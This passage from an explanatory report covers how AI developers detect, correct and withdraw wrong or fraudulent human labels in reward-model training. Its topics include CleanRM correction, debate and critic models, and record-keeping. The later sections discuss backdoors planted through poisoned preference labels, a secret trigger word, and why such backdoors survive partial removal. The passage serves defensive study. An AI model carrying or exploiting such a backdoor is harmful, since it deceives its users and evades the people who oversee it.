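A developer can also use expert labels to correct the rest of the dataset. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for single answers rated good (1) or bad (0). They note that the error rate for each answer generally can't be worked out from the noisy labels alone, so they use a small clean reference set.

The method estimates two error rates for each answer. The first, μ (mu), is the chance that graders would mark the answer as bad if it were good. The second, ν (nu), is the chance that they would mark it as good if it were bad. It then adjusts each label:

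corrected label = (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3. A label of 1 becomes 1.17 and a label of 0 becomes −0.5. If the answer is good, graders give it a 1 in 90% of cases, and the corrected labels average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1. If it is bad, they average 0. The correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong, but the errors cancel out on average.

To estimate μ and ν, a small network proposes rates for every answer. The method matches the corrected labels with clean labels on answers of similar meaning, and adjusts the rates until the two sets fit as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with a corrected loss. For an answer marked as good, this is

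[(1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad] / (1 − μ − ν).

In the example, this is 1.17 times the loss for a good answer minus 0.17 times the loss for a bad one. Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss the model would have had on the true labels. The proof requires the estimated rates to be correct and μ + ν to be less than 1.

A shared misconception can break the second condition. If graders mark the right dose as bad 70% of the time and the wrong dose as good 70% of the time, the two rates add up to 1.4. The formula would still work if given the true rates, because labels that are usually wrong can be reversed. But the proof that the method can find those rates assumes the estimated rates add up to less than 1.

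Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and added errors to the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data, so lower is better. SelectiveRM, described earlier, uses no clean labels, while TrainRef is the strongest competing method that uses them.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
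| HelpSteer | 0.107 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.122 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.102 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.086 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.049 |

CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though several other methods had a lower mean absolute error on each. Most of the improvement over ordinary training was also possible without clean labels, probably because the simulated errors could be found without outside evidence. Policies trained against the CleanRM reward model resisted harmful requests better. For one base model, the HarmBench safety score was 0.794 with CleanRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 with ordinary training.

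The clean labels in these tests were correct by construction, whereas a real developer has to buy them. HelpSteer has about 37,000 answers, so 5% is roughly 1,850 labels, or about 300 hours of expert work at ten minutes each. If the developer picks answers at random and one in twenty needs a specialist, only about 90 of the labels will be spread across all the specialist subjects. The developer would do better to spend most of the budget on the subjects where graders are most likely to be wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the cost of clean labels and have not yet extended the method to preference pairs.

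A clean reference set would also help close the detection gap that Wu described, because a developer could measure the reward model's accuracy on labels that don't contain the graders' mistakes.

### When most graders are unreliable

In theory, a few trusted judgments can be enough even when most graders are unreliable. Steinhardt and his co-authors consider a manager who wants to pick out the best items in a large collection. Some share of the raters, α (alpha), is reliable. The rest can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Their method works in three steps:

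1. Give each rater a random selection of items.
2. Find large groups of raters whose ratings fit together.
3. Rate a few random items yourself and trust the group that agrees with you best.

If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups that large, including theirs. The ratings therefore leave a short list of possibilities, and the manager chooses among them by rating some items personally. The manager does this last so that colluding raters can't adapt to those ratings.

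In the same way, a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time could settle the dispute about drug doses by checking five of the 200 disputed pairs. If one group is right about all 200, a majority of the pharmacist's five verdicts will favour that group 99% of the time. Five checks are enough because the ordinary labels already show which graders agree with one another and where the groups differ.

The number of ratings the manager needs does not grow with the size of the collection. If the manager wants the top share β (beta) of items and accepts a loss of ε (epsilon) in their average quality, the number grows roughly as 1 / (βε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of ordinary ratings per item grows as

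1 / (βα³ε⁴).

With α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the first expression is 200 and the second is 2.5 million, not counting unknown constants. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for ordinary raters is probably higher than necessary. Even so, the guarantee doesn't help a developer who has one label per pair. It also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and broadly agree with the manager about which items are better.

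*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends the idea beyond ratings. When most of the data may be corrupt, its algorithms return a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is nearly right. The number of verified examples needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends this theory by proving that a program can learn simple threshold rules even when most crowdworkers are adversarial. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only rough lists of candidates, which made the final answer rough too, and more accurate lists could improve it. These guarantees don't cover reward models built from large neural networks, but they suggest that a developer should use trusted checks to choose between competing explanations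 rather than to correct labels one at a time.

### Help for graders while they judge

Another approach is to give graders better evidence before they choose. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out errors in code. To get code with known errors, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe each one.

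CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. They still sometimes lacked necessary knowledge, such as how a particular software library works.

The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first grader had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated answers from the flawless group without a critique, only 6% received a rating that low. The critic evidently found errors that people had missed, but the comparison probably overstates its benefit. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and persuasive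 critiques may have led some contractors to accept problems that weren't real.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones. If 10,000 graders follow the same critic, they will all repeat its mistakes, and comparing their labels will not reveal those mistakes.

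Suppliers could also insert errors to test graders. An expert who adds a wrong dose to a correct answer creates a pair with a known winner, which can serve as a hidden test question. Graders who pass may still miss the mistakes models make naturally, since these differ from inserted ones.

Debate gives the judge an argument as well as an answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed and defended a solution while a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. The table compares debate with a version in which only the proposer speaks. Each row names the debating model first and the judge second.

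| Models | Judge wrong, proposer only | Judge wrong, debate | Wrong solutions the critic accepted | Correct solutions the critic rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 19.2% | 8.3% | 22% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 30.3% | 19.3% | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 19.5% | 12.1% | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 18.1% | 16.9% | 53% | 4% |
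| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 23.6% | 22.4% | 37% | 16% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs but made no significant difference to the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one.

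Debate also produced new errors. One critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In another case, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a bug that did not exist.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Dropping the later rebuttals made no measurable difference and cut the estimated cost per puzzle in the Opus pair from $1.55 to $0.76. Debate also helped less when the judge was better. When the first Qwen pair used the larger model as judge, the gain on the main measure fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

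Elasky and colleagues tested only AI judges on tasks with definite answers, so it is uncertain how well debate would help people judge medical or legal advice. An honest grader who can look up a disputed dose would probably benefit, but one who can't check the critic's claim can only decide whether to believe it, so the label mostly records the critic's opinion. Neither method helps with a fraudulent grader who doesn't read the argument.

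### Checks against reality

The best outside evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Besides the answer checks and code tests described earlier, developers can use software to verify each step of a proof. Yang and colleagues' survey of reward sources also lists game outcomes and observable changes in an environment, such as whether an agent completed a booking. These checks make a wrong label easy to find even if every grader agreed with it.

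These checks have gaps too. A test suite may miss a fault, as the students' tests sometimes did in Wen's study. Tests can also be wrong. While running debates on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues found tasks whose tests did not match the written instructions, and they built a corrected version. Proof-checking software can verify that a proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

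Yang and colleagues name creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks as areas where answers have no definite check. Several answers may be acceptable, and their quality may depend on context or on consequences that take years to appear. A developer can sometimes check part of such an answer, for example by looking up the statute that a legal memo cites, but this won't show whether the advice was wise.

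Checkable tasks can also expose unreliable graders. If a grader often prefers programs that fail their tests, the developer has good reason to doubt the rest of that grader's coding labels. Those errors are much weaker evidence about the grader's judgment of poetry or medicine, and a fraudulent grader may work carefully on the tasks that the supplier can check.

### What records make withdrawal possible?

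When a supplier discovers a fraud, the developer needs to find every label it affected. This is easy if records show who gave each label, but may be impossible otherwise. Some public datasets provide only combined scores without grader identities, so nobody can remove one person's work from them.

| Record | What it lets the developer or supplier do |
|---|---|
| Grader | Withdraw all of one person's work |
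| Account, with payment and device details | Find other accounts run by the same operator |
| Time of each label | Separate work done before and after an account changed hands |
| Batch and instructions | Find everyone who worked from a faulty guideline |
| Models trained on each batch | Identify which reward models and policies need repair |

The supplier should keep the same records for rubrics and reference answers. The developer doesn't need graders' names, so the supplier can keep the names itself and give each grader a permanent code to limit the sharing of personal data.

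Removing a fraudulent grader's labels wastes less data with good records of who supplied each label than with a filter. Suppose the grader supplied 2,000 of a dataset's 100,000 labels. Even if most of those were right, withdrawing them all would lose only 2% of the data, and qualified graders could then relabel the withdrawn pairs. A filter that wrongly flags 10% of correct labels would discard about five times as many and could still miss many of the errors.

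Nearly all the bad labels have to be withdrawn to undo their effects. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that even retraining image classifiers from scratch worked poorly when 80% or less of the poisoned examples had been identified, including when poison made up only 1% of the data. If the same holds for preference data, removing 32 accounts from a malicious ring of 40 might leave its backdoor in place. *Potion* (2024) adds that leading methods designed for privacy requests, where the developer knows which data to remove, fail at this task.

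A developer without good records can try to work backwards from a fault. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace abnormal behaviour to the training examples that caused it, starting from as little as one affected case. Retraining without those examples removed several kinds of poisoning. But someone has to notice the abnormal behaviour first, and people may not recognise a fluent false answer as abnormal.

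### Why deleting labels does not repair the policy

Deleting a label from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it. The reward model's parameters still reflect the label, and the policy's parameters reflect the resulting rewards. The developer therefore has to retrain the reward model without the bad labels and then repair the policy separately. With DPO, only the policy needs retraining.

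The safest repair starts from a copy of the policy saved before it trained on the bad labels or on rewards derived from them. Continuing from the damaged policy takes less training, but the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point will help preserve the fault. A backdoor may also survive because ordinary prompts don't contain the secret word that triggers it, so the corrected reward model has no bad behaviour to penalise.

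*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes a more limited repair. The method traces an unsatisfactory answer to the training data that gave it a high reward, reverses the effect of that data on the reward model, and then trains the policy further with the corrected reward model. The paper argues that deleting the data and retraining everything could make the policy worse on other prompts, because the same data may have taught it something useful. This is a good reason to keep labels from an honest grader, but it is weaker when the labels came from a saboteur.

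Attempts to remove bad data's influence without full retraining have had mixed results. *MUBox* (2025) tested several such methods on image classifiers, assuming the developer already knew which examples were bad. How well the methods worked depended heavily on the type of attack and its setting. One could no longer preserve the classifier's accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

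The damage may also have spread beyond the original policy if the developer used the reward model to label new pairs or trained a later model on the policy's answers. Deleting the original labels does not remove this derived data, so the records must cover it too. After the repair, the developer should test the new policy on prompts from the affected subject and have independent experts judge the answers.
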